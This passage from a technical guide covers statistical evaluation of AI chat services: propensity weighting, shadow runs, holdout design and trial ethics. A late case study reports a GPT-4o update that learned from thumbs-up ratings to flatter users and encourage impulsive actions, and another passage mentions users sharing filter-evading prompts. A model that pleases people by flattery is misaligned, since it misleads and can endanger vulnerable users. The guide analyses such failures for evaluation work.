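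Rebuilding the probabilities afterwards can be impossible. In *Beyond IPS*, Malmir, Radwan and colleagues (2026), who work at Meta, describe this problem in advertising systems like Meta's. Caches, audience rules and other business rules change the order of the ads after a model ranks them, often without leaving a record. The ranking policies also change over time, so the log mixes data from several policies. Even a single input can be hard to reconstruct. Agarwal and colleagues needed several weeks to reproduce one customer's click statistics, partly because the customer had changed how it collected them.

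A lab can check its stored probabilities by counting. If 100,000 requests each had a 10% chance of reaching A, then A should have answered 10,000 of them, give or take 200. If it answered 9,000, some other rule is probably changing the router's choices.

### Run inactive rules in shadow

A shadow decision is what an inactive rule or model would have decided about a real request. The lab runs that rule or model alongside the live system and stores its decisions without acting on them. Malmir and colleagues used this method on production traffic to find out which ads their candidate models would have chosen.

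Suppose the invented service also has a filter, which blocks 2,000 requests in a month. A candidate filter running in shadow would have blocked 1,500, including 1,200 of the same ones. The other 300 reached a model, so graders can read the answers. If 45 of those answers were harmful, the candidate would have stopped 45 that the live filter missed. But the candidate would also have allowed 800 requests that the live filter blocked. No model answered those, so the lab doesn't know how much harm they would have led to.

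A stored score can replace some shadow runs. If the filter blocks requests that score above 0.8, an analyst can count the requests between 0.7 and 0.8 to see how many more a stricter threshold would have blocked. If the log contains only "blocked" or "allowed", the analyst has to rerun the old classifier on the old text, and may not have either. In both cases, the analysis leaves out how users would have reacted to the candidate filter. They might have reworded a blocked request and tried again.

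### Weight each harm by the chance of observing it

The weights that corrected the stratified sample can also correct for the router, which in effect samples conversations for A. This method is called inverse propensity weighting, and *Causal LLM Routing* (Tsiourvas, Sun and Perakis, 2025) traces it to Horvitz and Thompson's 1952 paper on sampling.

In the invented service, A would give 4,000 harmful responses if it answered every sensitive conversation. The router sends a random 10% of these conversations to A, so the lab should observe about 400 of the 4,000. Dividing 400 by 10% gives 4,000 again. In symbols, with p(A | s) as the probability that a conversation of kind s reaches A:

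E[1{M = A} × Y | S = s] = p(A | s) × E[Y(A) | S = s]

The term 1{M = A} is 1 if A answered and 0 otherwise. The two factors on the right can be separated because, within each kind of conversation, the router's draw has nothing to do with how A would have answered. Dividing both sides by p(A | s) and averaging over all conversations gives

E[Y(A)] = E[1{M = A} × Y / p(A | S)]

To estimate this from a log, the analyst adds up 1 / p(A | S) for every harmful response from A and divides by the total number of conversations.

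| Kind | Harmful responses from A | Chance of reaching A | Weight of each | Estimate if A answered all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 400 | 10% | 10 | 4,000 |
| Ordinary | 810 | 90% | 1.11 | 900 |
| Both | 1,210 | | | 4,900 |

The result is 4,900 per million, or 0.49%, the same as when we averaged A's harm rates over the two kinds of conversation. The methods are equally easy with only two kinds, but a real router may use a risk score with thousands of values, and a table with a row for each would be mostly empty. Weighting avoids the table because it needs only one stored probability per conversation.

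When the lab grades every conversation, the 95% margin of error is about 0.04 percentage points. If it grades only the stratified sample of 20,000, it multiplies the two weights, so a harmful sensitive response from A counts as 16.7 × 10, or 167. The margin grows to about 0.17 points.

The same log can be used to evaluate a router that has never run. Each harmful response gets a weight equal to the probability that the new router would choose the model that produced it, divided by the probability that the old router would. The planned router R\* sends sensitive conversations only to B and ordinary ones only to A, so B's 900 harmful responses in sensitive conversations and A's 810 in ordinary ones each get a weight of 1 / 0.9, and all the others get 0. The weights add up to 1,900, or 0.19%, as before. Agarwal and colleagues cite a calculation that such a log can be used to evaluate a billion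 policies with the data needed for 21 ordinary A/B tests, which compare two versions on live users.

Bottou and colleagues tested the method on Bing's advertising system. Before placing ads on a page, the system multiplied the minimum score for a prominent position by a random number, which averaged 1 and was between 0.52 and 1.74 in 95% of cases. From 22 million pages recorded over five weeks, they estimated what would have happened with other minimum scores. Their estimates closely matched the results from a separate group of pages where the minimum was about 18% lower. The randomisation slightly increased the number of prominent ads but had no significant effect on clicks or revenue.

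A lab could vary its router's risk threshold in the same way. Requests near the threshold would sometimes go to A and sometimes to B, while clearly dangerous ones would always go to B. The lab could then evaluate a slightly different threshold, but it couldn't estimate how A would do if it answered every request.

### Self-normalised and doubly robust estimates

In a small sample, plain weighting can give impossible results. Suppose the lab wants to know how often A's answers are harmless and looks at 100 sensitive conversations. The router should send about 10 to A, but by chance it sends 14, and all 14 answers are harmless. Each answer has a weight of 10, so the estimate is 140 out of 100, or 140%.

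The self-normalised estimator divides by the sum of the weights of A's conversations instead of the number of conversations. Here that gives 140 / 140, or 100%. *A comparative study of counterfactual estimators* (2017) describes it as a compromise between the plain average and basic weighting. In the simulations of *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025), it reduced the error in some cases where the weights were very large, made little difference in others, and sometimes increased the error slightly. It hardly matters for rare harms, and would lower the standard error of A's harm rate in the invented service by less than 1%. It is more useful for common outcomes, such as good ratings.

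The doubly robust estimator combines weighting with a prediction. The analyst first predicts A's harm rate for every conversation, including those that B answered. Where A did answer, the analyst compares the prediction with what happened, weights the difference, and adds it to the total:

estimate = average of [ r(S) + 1{M = A} × (Y − r(S)) / p(A | S) ]

where r(S) is the predicted harm rate. Suppose the prediction for sensitive conversations is 3% instead of the true 4%, and the prediction for ordinary ones is right. The predictions alone give 3,000 + 900 = 3,900 harmful responses. But in the 10,000 sensitive conversations that A answered, there were 400 harmful responses instead of the predicted 300. The extra 100, at a weight of 10, add 1,000 and bring the total to 4,900.

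The estimator is called doubly robust because it also works when the prediction is right but the propensity is wrong. The table shows the estimated total if the log wrongly records A's share of sensitive conversations as 20%.

| | Recorded propensity 10% (right) | Recorded propensity 20% (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting alone | 4,900 | 2,900 |
| Doubly robust, prediction 4% (right) | 4,900 | 4,900 |
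| Doubly robust, prediction 3% (wrong) | 4,900 | 4,400 |

When the prediction and the weighting are both wrong, the estimate is wrong, though in this example it is closer to the truth than an estimate from either one alone. Bottou and colleagues point out that a good predictor also makes the estimate less noisy. To do this for rare harms, the predictor would have to identify which conversations are likely to go wrong, because knowing only the overall rate of 4% barely reduces the noise.

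### When few conversations reach a model

Suppose the lab becomes more cautious and sends only 0.1% of sensitive conversations to A. In a month A answers 100 of them and gives about four harmful responses, each with a weight of 1,000. The estimated number of harmful responses in sensitive conversations still averages 4,000, but its standard error is about 2,000 (√4 × 1,000). A's estimated overall rate would be 0.19% in a month with one harmful response to a sensitive conversation and 0.89% in a month with eight. About one month in 55 would have none, and the estimate would be 0.09%.

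If no sensitive conversations reach A, there is nothing to weight. A's ordinary conversations still imply 900 harmful responses per million. In the 100,000 sensitive ones, A could have given any number from 0 to 100,000. The data alone therefore place its overall rate between 0.09% and 10.09%, and another year of the same data would not narrow the range. Bottou and colleagues give the general form. When outcomes lie between 0 and 1,

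C ≤ E[Y(A)] ≤ C + (1 − W)

where C is the weighted estimate from the conversations that could have reached A (0.09%) and W is their share of all conversations (90%).

The lab can narrow the range by making assumptions. If it assumes that A's harm rate on sensitive conversations is at least B's 1% and at most 10%, the overall rate is between 0.19% and 1.09%. Anyone who publishes the narrower range should also publish the assumptions, because no one can confirm them from the log.

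Self-normalising hides the problem. It divides the 900 harmful responses by 900,000, the sum of the remaining weights, and gives 0.10%. That is A's harm rate on ordinary conversations, but it looks like an estimate for all conversations. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) explains that the method assumes the weights average 1, which is no longer true when the log doesn't cover every choice being evaluated.

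*Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) distinguishes this kind of gap from two harder cases. In the first, the router makes no random choices, so every probability is 0 or 1. In the second, the option is new. For example, a lab about to launch a third model, C, has no logged conversations with it, so weighting can't help.

#### Effective sample size

A common warning sign of weak overlap is a small effective sample size, the number of equally weighted conversations that would give about the same precision:

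effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

Under the original router, A answered 820,000 conversations, with an effective sample size of 500,000. When only 0.1% of sensitive conversations reach A, the effective sample size drops to about 9,900. *Counterfactual Learning of Stochastic Policies with Continuous Actions* (2020) recommends the statistician Art Owen's rule of rejecting an estimate if its effective sample size is below 1% of the actual one. Since 9,900 is 1.2% of the conversations A answered but 0.99% of all conversations, the estimate passes only if the analyst uses the first total.

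The effective sample size also doesn't detect the worst case, in which no sensitive conversations reach A. The remaining 810,000 conversations all have the same weight, so the effective sample size is 810,000, the highest possible for that many conversations. The analyst should therefore also check that the weights add up to about the total number of conversations. Here they add up to 900,000 instead of a million because a tenth of the traffic is missing.

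Li (2026), in *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?*, simulated many logs and found that effective sample size was useful for comparing ways of collecting data. It was much less useful for ranking candidate policies within a single log, and a cut-off that worked in one setting didn't work in others. Li also found that overlap depends mainly on how much the old and new policies disagree. For example, the log that sends 0.1% of sensitive conversations to A is very poor for evaluating a policy of using A for everyone, but it works well for evaluating R\*, which would send those conversations to B anyway.

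Some analysts cap large weights to make the estimate steadier. With a cap of 100, the four harmful sensitive responses would count for 400 instead of 4,000, and A's overall rate would be 0.13%. That figure would vary little from month to month, but it is about a quarter of the true rate. Bottou and colleagues instead drop the largest weights and widen the range to allow for what they dropped. They report this uncertainty separately from the uncertainty due to a small sample, because more data of the same kind fixes a small sample but not poor coverage, which requires the lab to change how it collects the data.

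### Restore overlap with a small random share

The lab can restore overlap by sending a small random share of sensitive conversations to A. Since A is more harmful than B, this would increase harm, and the lab needs to consider the ethics of random assignment first. The table compares different shares with sending every sensitive conversation to B.

| Sensitive conversations sent to A | Harmful responses from A | Weight of each | Standard error of the 4,000 | Extra harmful responses a month |
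|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 400 | 10 | 200 | 300 |
| 1% | 40 | 100 | 630 | 30 |
| 0.1% | 4 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3 |
| None | 0 | – | No estimate | 0 |

With a 1% share, the lab can tell that A's rate on sensitive conversations is probably between 2.8% and 5.2%. That is enough to show that A is worse than B, but it causes about 30 extra harmful responses. The lab can also pool data over time. A 0.1% share for a year would give about 48 harmful responses and a standard error of 14% of the estimate, but only if neither A nor its instructions changed during the year.

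The lab could also exclude the riskiest requests from the random share. If it always sent the 10,000 most dangerous conversations to B, the estimate would still work for the other conversations, and the excluded 1% of traffic would widen the final range by one percentage point.

*Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Douglas, Persson and Provost, 2026) studies how to choose the probabilities. If the designer knows nothing about the outcomes or the policies to be evaluated later, giving every option an equal chance is best in the worst case. With more knowledge, it is best to favour options that the new policy would choose and that often produce the outcome of interest. In one simulation with 10,000 possible recommendations, 1,000 observations collected this way gave estimates as accurate as 100,000 collected uniformly.

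A streaming service measures whether users play the recommended song, so collecting good data also pleases them. When a lab measures harm, the same mathematics leads to more harm. The most precise comparison of A and B would choose between them in proportion to the square roots of their harm rates. On sensitive conversations, that would send two-thirds to A, the more harmful model, and cause about 2,000 extra harmful responses a month, so a lab should accept a less precise estimate.

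The router should normally make its random choice once per conversation. If it chose again at every turn, with a 10% chance of A each time, a ten-turn conversation would have a one in ten billion chance of going entirely to A. The problem is harder for AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps. *The Replay Gap* (2026) points out that when the action is a piece of text, the logged model would almost never have written exactly what another model would write. Weighting then fails, even if the log contains every probability.

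### What router research has found

Researchers who train routers have mostly avoided this problem by using datasets in which every model has answered every prompt. *RouterWorld* (2026) calls this the dominant assumption in the field and notes that a company would usually have to rerun its requests through every model to get such data. *OrcaRouter* (2026), by contrast, includes a training method in which the router receives only the score of the model it picked.

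Tsiourvas and colleagues measured how much worse a router performs when it is trained on a biased log without correction. They took 44,241 prompts that 13 models had all answered, then simulated a log by keeping one answer per prompt, picked at random but favouring models that had been more accurate on that prompt. When only accuracy counted, a router trained on this log without correction scored 66.9, the best router trained on it with a doubly robust correction scored 85.0, and a router trained on all the answers scored 86.0.

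Those results probably overstate how well the correction works, because the simulated log had good overlap. If accuracy runs from 0 to 1, every model had at least a 3% chance of answering each prompt, and few real routers spread prompts that evenly. And when the researchers gave cost more weight, one of the corrected methods did worse than the uncorrected router.

They also had to estimate the propensities from the log. Frauen and colleagues warn that errors in such estimates can carry over into the final result and invalidate its confidence intervals. They recommend double machine learning, a family of methods that includes doubly robust estimation and reduces the effect of these errors. A lab that stores its router's true probabilities avoids much of the problem.

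### Overrides and missing grades

A stored propensity is wrong if another system changes the router's choice afterwards. Agarwal and colleagues saw this on the MSN homepage, where editors sometimes pinned a story in place. When they simulated overrides in 10% of the training data but kept the original propensities, predicted and actual performance differed by a factor of three.

Suppose that after the router sends 10,000 sensitive conversations to A, a load balancer moves a random half of them to B. A now gives 200 harmful responses instead of 400. If the analyst divides by the router's 10%, the estimate for all sensitive conversations is 2,000, half the true number. The actual chance of getting A was 10% × 50%, or 5%, and 200 / 0.05 gives the correct 4,000.

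An override based on risk does more damage to the estimate. Suppose a safeguard moves a conversation from A to B whenever it falls in the more dangerous half of sensitive conversations. A's harm rate would have been 7% on that half and is 1% on the other. A gives 50 harmful responses, and dividing that count by either 10% (the router's probability of choosing A) or 5% (the share A received after the override) gives the wrong total. The dangerous half had no chance of reaching A, so the lab has lost overlap for 50,000 of the 100,000 sensitive conversations. The lab can discover this only if it logs both the router's choice and the override.

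Missing grades cause a similar bias. Frauen and colleagues note that human graders may skip long or difficult examples. Suppose half of A's 10,000 sensitive conversations are long, with a harm rate of 7%, and half are short, with a rate of 1%. Graders finish all the short ones but only 40% of the long ones. They find 190 harmful responses in 7,000 conversations, or 2.7%, although the true rate is 4%. If grading depends only on length, the analyst can correct the bias by also dividing by the chance of being graded. Each harmful response in a long conversation then has a weight of 1 / (0.1 × 0.4), or 25, and the weighted total is 140 × 25 + 50 × 10 = 4,000.

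Outcomes that arrive late need a fixed waiting period. The MSN system waited ten minutes for a click on every story, so that stories with fast clicks didn't gain an advantage. A lab that counts complaints could wait 30 days after each conversation before including that conversation in the data. Otherwise a model that users complain about quickly would look worse than one whose mistakes take longer to notice.

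### Limit the privacy cost

A more detailed log also contains more personal information. A self-harm score next to an account number is sensitive even after the lab has deleted the conversation. Plan, software version and exact time together may be enough to identify someone.

Once a conversation has been graded, inverse propensity weighting needs only the name of the model that answered, the probability that this model was chosen, the probability that the conversation was selected for grading, and the grade. The lab can therefore keep these values and delete the conversation. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* supports a similar separation, because recording prompts and answers is optional and companies can store them apart from the technical record. However, the lab can't regrade a conversation under a new definition of harm or run a new classifier on it after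 deleting it.

The lab could also keep the full record only for conversations it has randomly selected for grading. In the invented service, that is 20,000 out of a million, or 2%. But the stratified sample includes 6% of sensitive conversations and only 1.6% of ordinary ones, so people who asked about drug doses or self-harm are overrepresented in the records the lab keeps. Their records need the strictest access rules and the earliest deletion dates.

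## Design randomised holdouts for safety questions

Sending a few conversations to another model at random shows the lab how two models handle similar requests, but not what happens to people who get the cautious model every day for a month, or whether a warning stops them asking about dangerous doses. To measure those effects, the lab needs a holdout, a randomly chosen group that doesn't get the intervention. Unlike most A/B tests, which compare how much people like different versions of a product, a safety holdout measures harm. That usually takes a much larger sample, and the holdout may leave some people without a protection that would have helped them.

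### Write the plan before the first conversation

Suppose the invented service hasn't built its router yet. Model A answers everyone, model B is new, and the lab wants to know whether sending sensitive conversations to B would reduce harm. It could write this plan:

| Choice | Plan |
|---|---|
| Intervention | B answers instead of A when a classifier marks the user's first message as sensitive |
| Unit | The account, with one sensitive conversation graded from each |
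| Outcome | A harmful response anywhere in the conversation, judged by graders who can't see which model answered |
| Size and duration | 420 conversations per arm, spread over 14 days |
| Stopping rule | One early check, after 210 per arm: stop if B has at least ten more harmful conversations than A |
| Analysis | Difference between the two harm rates, by assigned arm, with a 95% interval |

The lab fixes all of this in advance so that it can't choose whichever outcome or end date suits it after seeing the results. Repeated checking also makes false positives more likely. If the two models are equally harmful and the lab runs a 5% significance test after each of ten equal batches, it has about a 19% chance of finding a "significant" difference at least once. Using a threshold of about 1% at each check brings the overall risk back to 5%. The rule in the table lets the lab stop early only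 if B looks worse, which would happen by chance in about one test in a hundred if the models were equally harmful.

Holdouts suit interventions that the lab can switch on or off for individual accounts and whose benefit is uncertain. Examples are a default that turns memory on, the risk score at which a router changes models, a warning shown before an answer about doses, and a daily message limit. Holdouts are much less suitable for safeguards against determined attackers. If 1% of accounts lack a safeguard, someone who opens 100 accounts has a 63% chance of getting at least one without it.

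The lab should count users who change a default in the arm it assigned them to, which is called intention-to-treat analysis, because people who change settings differ from people who don't. This measures the effect of the default rather than the effect of using the feature. *Addressing Hidden Imperfections in Online Experimentation* (2022) makes the same distinction between offering a video and playing it. Suppose 90% of users have memory on when it is the default and 30% when it isn't, and the harm rates of the two arms differ by 0.03 percentage points. Dividing that difference by the 60-point gap in use gives the effect of using memory, 0.05 percentage points, for people whose use depends on the default, provided the default affects harm only through memory.

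How long a holdout should run depends on how quickly the effect appears. Most of the A/B tests of a code-suggestion tool in *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) ran for at least seven days, and the shortest ran for five. Running for a whole number of weeks makes sense for a chat service too, since weekday and weekend questions differ. But people who notice a warning in the first week may have stopped noticing it by the eighth.

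A series of short tests also can't replace a long one. The Copilot team usually compared each new version with whatever was in production at the time, and never directly compared its final model with the original setup. To measure the total effect of a year's changes, a lab has to keep one group of users off all of them. Twitter held out 1% of users worldwide when it introduced its personalised timeline in 2016, and *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021) used data from that group. Even so, the treatment changed over time, because Twitter had used differences between the groups to improve the ranking.

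#### Other changes during the experiment

In autumn 2020, researchers gave a random group of Facebook users a chronological news feed and compared them with users of the normal, algorithmic feed. The algorithmic feed had a 40.9% lower share of untrustworthy content. But during the experiment, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to that feed, aimed at false claims of voter fraud after the US election. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, used a separate Meta dataset to estimate that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% around that time. The periods don't match exactly and the studies define untrustworthy content differently, but part of the benefit credited to the algorithm may have come from the emergency measures.

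The researchers had preregistered their plan, but Meta didn't register changes to its feed. A lab can't always postpone an urgent fix until a holdout ends, but it can apply the fix to both arms where possible, record the date, and report results from before and after that date separately.

### How many conversations it takes

The usual standard for sample size is 5% significance and 80% power. That means a 5% chance of a false alarm if the arms don't differ, and an 80% chance of detecting a difference of the expected size if it exists. With harm rates p₁ and p₂, each arm needs about

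n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to those two standards.

| Comparison | Harm rates | Graded conversations per arm |
|---|---|---|
| A modest improvement in a rare harm | 0.15% and 0.12% | 235,000 |
| A or B for sensitive conversations, grading all conversations | 0.49% and 0.19% | 5,900 |
| A or B for sensitive conversations, grading only those | 4% and 1% | 420 |

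The sample in the first row is too large for human graders to read. Ten people who each read 200 conversations a day would need 235 working days for the two arms. The automatic grader from the sampling example catches 80% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 0.3% of harmless ones. Used alone, it would raise the requirement to about 1.1 million conversations per arm because of its false alarms. If people check every flag, the requirement falls to about 294,000 per arm, and they read only about 2,400 flagged conversations in total.

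Small holdouts take a long time to collect enough data. If the invented service held out 1% of its traffic, it would collect 10,000 held-out conversations a month. To detect the difference between rates of 0.15% and 0.12%, it would need about 130,000 of them, or 13 months of data, even if it knew the other arm's rate exactly. A lab without that much time can look for a more common outcome that precedes the harm, or combine a small experiment with replay.

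An experiment that is too small can make a dangerous change look safe. With 5,900 conversations per arm and a harm rate of 0.15% in both, the lab would see about nine harmful conversations in each arm. The 95% interval for the difference would run from −0.14 to +0.14 percentage points, so the new version could have nearly twice the old one's harm rate. Reporting "no significant increase" would be accurate but of little use, so the lab should publish the interval.

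### Choose the unit to randomise

| Unit | Suits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Message | Wording of a one-off notice | Earlier messages from the other arm stay in the conversation and influence later ones |
| Conversation | Router thresholds | One person gets both versions and may start again to get a different answer |
| Account | Defaults, warnings, limits | People with a second account may be in both arms |
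| Region | Changes that users talk about or share | Few units, and a local event affects much of one arm |

Randomising larger units requires more data, because conversations from one account or region resemble each other. If a lab grades m conversations per unit and the correlation between them is ρ, it should multiply the sample by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With five conversations per account and a correlation of 0.1, the 420 becomes about 590. With 1,000 conversations per region and a correlation of only 0.01, it becomes about 4,600, but these would come from fewer than five regions per arm, so one local news story could decide the result.

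Account switching reduces the measured difference between the arms. Suppose 20% of each arm's sensitive conversations take place under the other arm's rules because people moved to a second account. A true difference of 3 percentage points would then be measured as 1.8, and the lab would need about 1,180 conversations per arm instead of 420.

The distortion is sometimes harder to predict. *The Identity Fragmentation Bias* (Lin and Misra, 2020) studies advertising data in which one shopper appears as several people, for example by seeing an advert on a phone and buying on a laptop. If every device has the same chance of treatment, the estimated effect is too small by a factor equal to the number of devices per person, so an analyst can correct it by multiplying by that number. If the chances differ, the bias can go in either direction, even in an experiment. In one online retailer's data,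 treating each device as a separate person made adverts look more effective than they were. A lab that tests message limits should expect this kind of bias, because a limit gives people a reason to open another account.

#### When the two arms affect each other

Spillover occurs when one person's treatment changes another person's outcome. On Twitter, people without the personalised timeline still saw posts shared by people who had it. Huszár and colleagues therefore thought their comparison probably underestimated the effect of personalisation. In a chat service, a user in one arm might post a prompt that gets past the filter, and users in the other arm might copy it. The arms can also share hardware, so if the new router sends far more traffic to B, B slows down for users in both arms.

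Shared training data causes a subtler spillover. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) describes a field experiment in which one group of users received more recently published content. Users in the control group also began to consume more of it, although nobody had changed their algorithm. This happened because both groups' algorithms learned from the same data. The experimenters had randomised whole countries to limit users' influence on each other, so social influence was an unlikely explanation.

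This can make the worse system look better in the test. Suppose a lab tests two routers that both retrain every night on the combined log. The greedy router always picks the model with the best results so far, while the exploring router sends 5% of sensitive conversations to model A to keep collecting data on it. On its own, the greedy router could settle on A after a few unlucky results with model B and keep using it, leaving the harm rate at 4%. During the test, the exploring router's data corrects this error, so the greedy router has a harm rate of 1% and the exploring router 1.15%. The lab therefore launches the greedy router, which no longer gets the data that corrected it.

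Separate training data would prevent this, but each router would learn from less data. The lab could also switch all users between routers on alternate days, though effects can carry over into the next day. Li and colleagues suggest an easier check for labs that introduce a change gradually. If overall results get worse as the apparent winner receives more traffic, it is probably the worse option.

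### Compare only the affected conversations

If the lab grades everything, the test of B needs 5,900 graded conversations per arm, because about 5,300 of them are ordinary conversations that A answers in both arms. These add noise but no information about B, and leaving them out cuts the grading by a factor of 14. To find the effect on the whole service, the lab multiplies the 3-point difference by the share of conversations that are sensitive (10%) and gets 0.3 points.

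*Zero to Hero* (Deng, Kanai and colleagues, 2021) gives a rule of thumb for this method, which online experimenters call triggered analysis. If a change affects 5% of users, analysing only those users reduces the variance of the estimated overall effect about twentyfold. The rule works when the outcome varies about as much among affected users as among others, as purchases might. It doesn't work for harm, because most harm occurs in the sensitive conversations. The lab still needs about 4,200 conversations of traffic per arm to find 420 sensitive ones, only 29% fewer than the 5,900 it would need without triggered analysis. So the method greatly reduces the grading but doesn't shorten the test much.

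The lab must select the affected conversations in the same way in both arms. In the arm with B, the classifier sends the conversations it flags to B. In the other arm, the same version of the classifier must run in shadow, logging its decisions without acting on them. Suppose the lab instead selects the control conversations with an older classifier, which flags only the more dangerous half of sensitive conversations. Model A has a harm rate of 7% on that half and 4% on all sensitive conversations. Even if A answered every conversation in both arms, the measured harm rate would be 3 points lower in the "B" arm.

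The classifier should also flag conversations before the intervention can affect them. If it reads the model's answers, arm A's blunter replies may trigger more flags than arm B's, and the flagged conversations will no longer be comparable. Comparing the number of flagged conversations in each arm can reveal this problem. When each arm has half the accounts, a split as uneven as 10,000 to 9,500 would occur by chance in only about one in 3,000 tests, if the conversations are independent. *Network experimentation at scale* (2020) proposes a similar check, which treats being flagged as an outcome and tests whether the assigned arm affects it.

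Over several weeks, even first messages can differ, because users who find B too cautious may stop asking it sensitive questions. To deal with this, the lab can select accounts at their first flagged message and then follow all their conversations, flagged or not. *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (2018) describes this as the more widely used form of triggered analysis, in part because it doesn't assume the effect is limited to the sessions where the change appears.

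When people have to opt in, the control arm has no shadow decisions because nobody in it received an invitation. Deng and colleagues reweight the control group to resemble the people who received an invitation and ignored it. Any remaining difference between those two groups should be due to chance, so the analyst can use it to remove noise from the main comparison. In one real experiment, this reduced the variance by a factor of 60.

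### Ethical limits and alternatives

The main objection to a safety holdout is that it deliberately leaves people with less protection, usually without asking them. In the planned test, the lab expects about 17 harmful conversations in A's arm and four in B's. Giving everyone B would spare about 13 people.

A lab can reasonably defend a holdout while it doesn't know whether B is safer than A. A was already answering everyone, so nobody loses a protection they had, and B might turn out worse. Launching B for all 100,000 sensitive conversations a month would also be an experiment, with more people in it and no comparison group. This defence fails once the router has been running for a month and the logged harm rates are 4% for A and 1% for B over 100,000 conversations. Moving people back to A would then expose them to a known danger just to confirm that result. A lab shouldn't remove a protection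 that it knows prevents serious harm, however useful the data would be.

It can still randomise something else:

| Alternative | Example | What it can no longer estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Compare acceptable variants | Two warnings, both of which the safety team would approve | The effect of having a warning at all |
| Randomise the order of a staged rollout | Four random groups of accounts get the safeguard in weeks one to four | Any effect that takes longer than the rollout, such as users learning to ignore a warning |
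| Randomise near an uncertain threshold | Only conversations with borderline risk scores go to A or B at random | The effect on clearly dangerous or clearly harmless conversations |
| Randomise human review | Every user gets the same protected response, and staff review a random half of flagged conversations | The effect of the response itself |

Randomising near the router's threshold can keep total harm about the same. Suppose the router sends conversations above a certain risk score to B, and that near this score A's harm rate is 2% and B's is 1%. The lab needs about 2,300 conversations per arm to detect this difference. If half of those 4,600 conversations fall above the threshold, the router would have sent 2,300 to B anyway, so random assignment changes who gets B but not how many people do. Some individuals are still worse off, so the lab should make the range of scores narrow enough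 that it could defend either model for everyone in it.

Reviewing a random half of flagged conversations shows how often the flags are right and whether review reduces later harm from the accounts involved. Staff must still be able to act on an emergency in the other half.

Consent matters more when the possible harm is psychological. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) argues that users should know about experiments on their emotional wellbeing and opt in to them. But volunteers may differ from other users, so the result may not apply to people unlike them.

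### The update that passed its A/B tests

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it much more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began a full rollback the next day.

The update had done well in A/B tests on a small number of users. These tests measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and usage patterns (OpenAI, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries (*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, 2025) that users preferred this version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said HH felt off. OpenAI had no launch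 test for sycophancy, and it decided that the users' reactions outweighed its testers' doubts.

The randomised test correctly showed that users liked HH. But liking was a poor outcome to measure for this question, because people tend to like flattery. OpenAI had also trained the model partly to be liked, since the update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal. Testing HH on the same kind of rating could show that the training had succeeded, but it couldn't reveal that the model had learned to please people in a harmful way.

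Sycophancy was the right outcome to measure, and graders could have detected a rise in sycophantic answers from 5% to 8% with about 1,050 conversations per arm. The most serious consequences would have been much harder to detect. Hill and Valentino-DeVries cite OpenAI's later estimate that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Detecting a rise from 0.07% to 0.10% would take about 148,000 users per arm, so a small A/B test would probably miss it.

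The choice of control group was a problem too. OpenAI returned to GG, a version from late March that Hill and Valentino-DeVries also describe as sycophantic. If GG was the control in the A/B tests, as seems likely, even a test that measured the right outcome would have shown only how much more sycophantic HH was than GG. Comparing HH with an older version or a fixed standard for acceptable answers would have shown the whole problem.

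OpenAI afterwards promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good. In 2026 the Copilot team used a broadly similar method, considering each result alongside a target stated in advance, measures that mustn't get worse, and hands-on testing.

### The trial of chatbot use and wellbeing

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab studied emotional use of ChatGPT with both a randomised trial and platform data, so the two can be compared. For the platform data, they ran classifiers over 398,707 conversations to look for emotional cues, such as a user seeking support or the model using a pet name. Most classifiers flagged voice conversations three to ten times as often as text conversations. An analyst with only this data might conclude that speaking to a chatbot, rather than typing, makes people more emotionally involved with it.

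For the trial, the researchers recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 finished. They gave each person a specially prepared ChatGPT account and asked them to use it for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned people to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations, which made nine groups.

| | Platform data | Trial |
|---|---|---|
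| Who chose voice or text | The user | The researchers, at random |
| Emotional cues with voice | 3–10 times as common as with text, for most cues | No clear increase |
| Wellbeing | Short survey of volunteers, with 4,076 responses | Repeated questionnaires during the study |
| Main weakness | People who choose voice differ from those who don't | Assigned use, and too few people to study rare harms |

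Phang and colleagues conclude that people who want emotional conversations choose voice more often. The platform figure is still useful for deciding where to look for emotional dependence, since many of the emotional conversations happen in voice. It doesn't show that removing voice would reduce emotional conversations.

The trial's finding is limited because people had to use a mode, and sometimes discuss a topic, that they might never have chosen. The researchers expected this to dampen emotional use. Nearly 70% of participants had never used voice before, and those assigned to it could still type. Voice could therefore have a stronger effect on people who seek it out than on the average participant.

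*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that both voice groups were less lonely and less emotionally dependent than the text group after adjusting for time spent. The largest effect was a coefficient of −0.11 for emotional dependence, on a scale from 1 to 5. But the mode affected time spent, which averaged 4.35 minutes a day with text, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging one. Adjusting for time spent therefore leaves out any harm that voice does by keeping people talking for longer. Randomisation protects only the comparison between the groups as assigned, whatever their usage.

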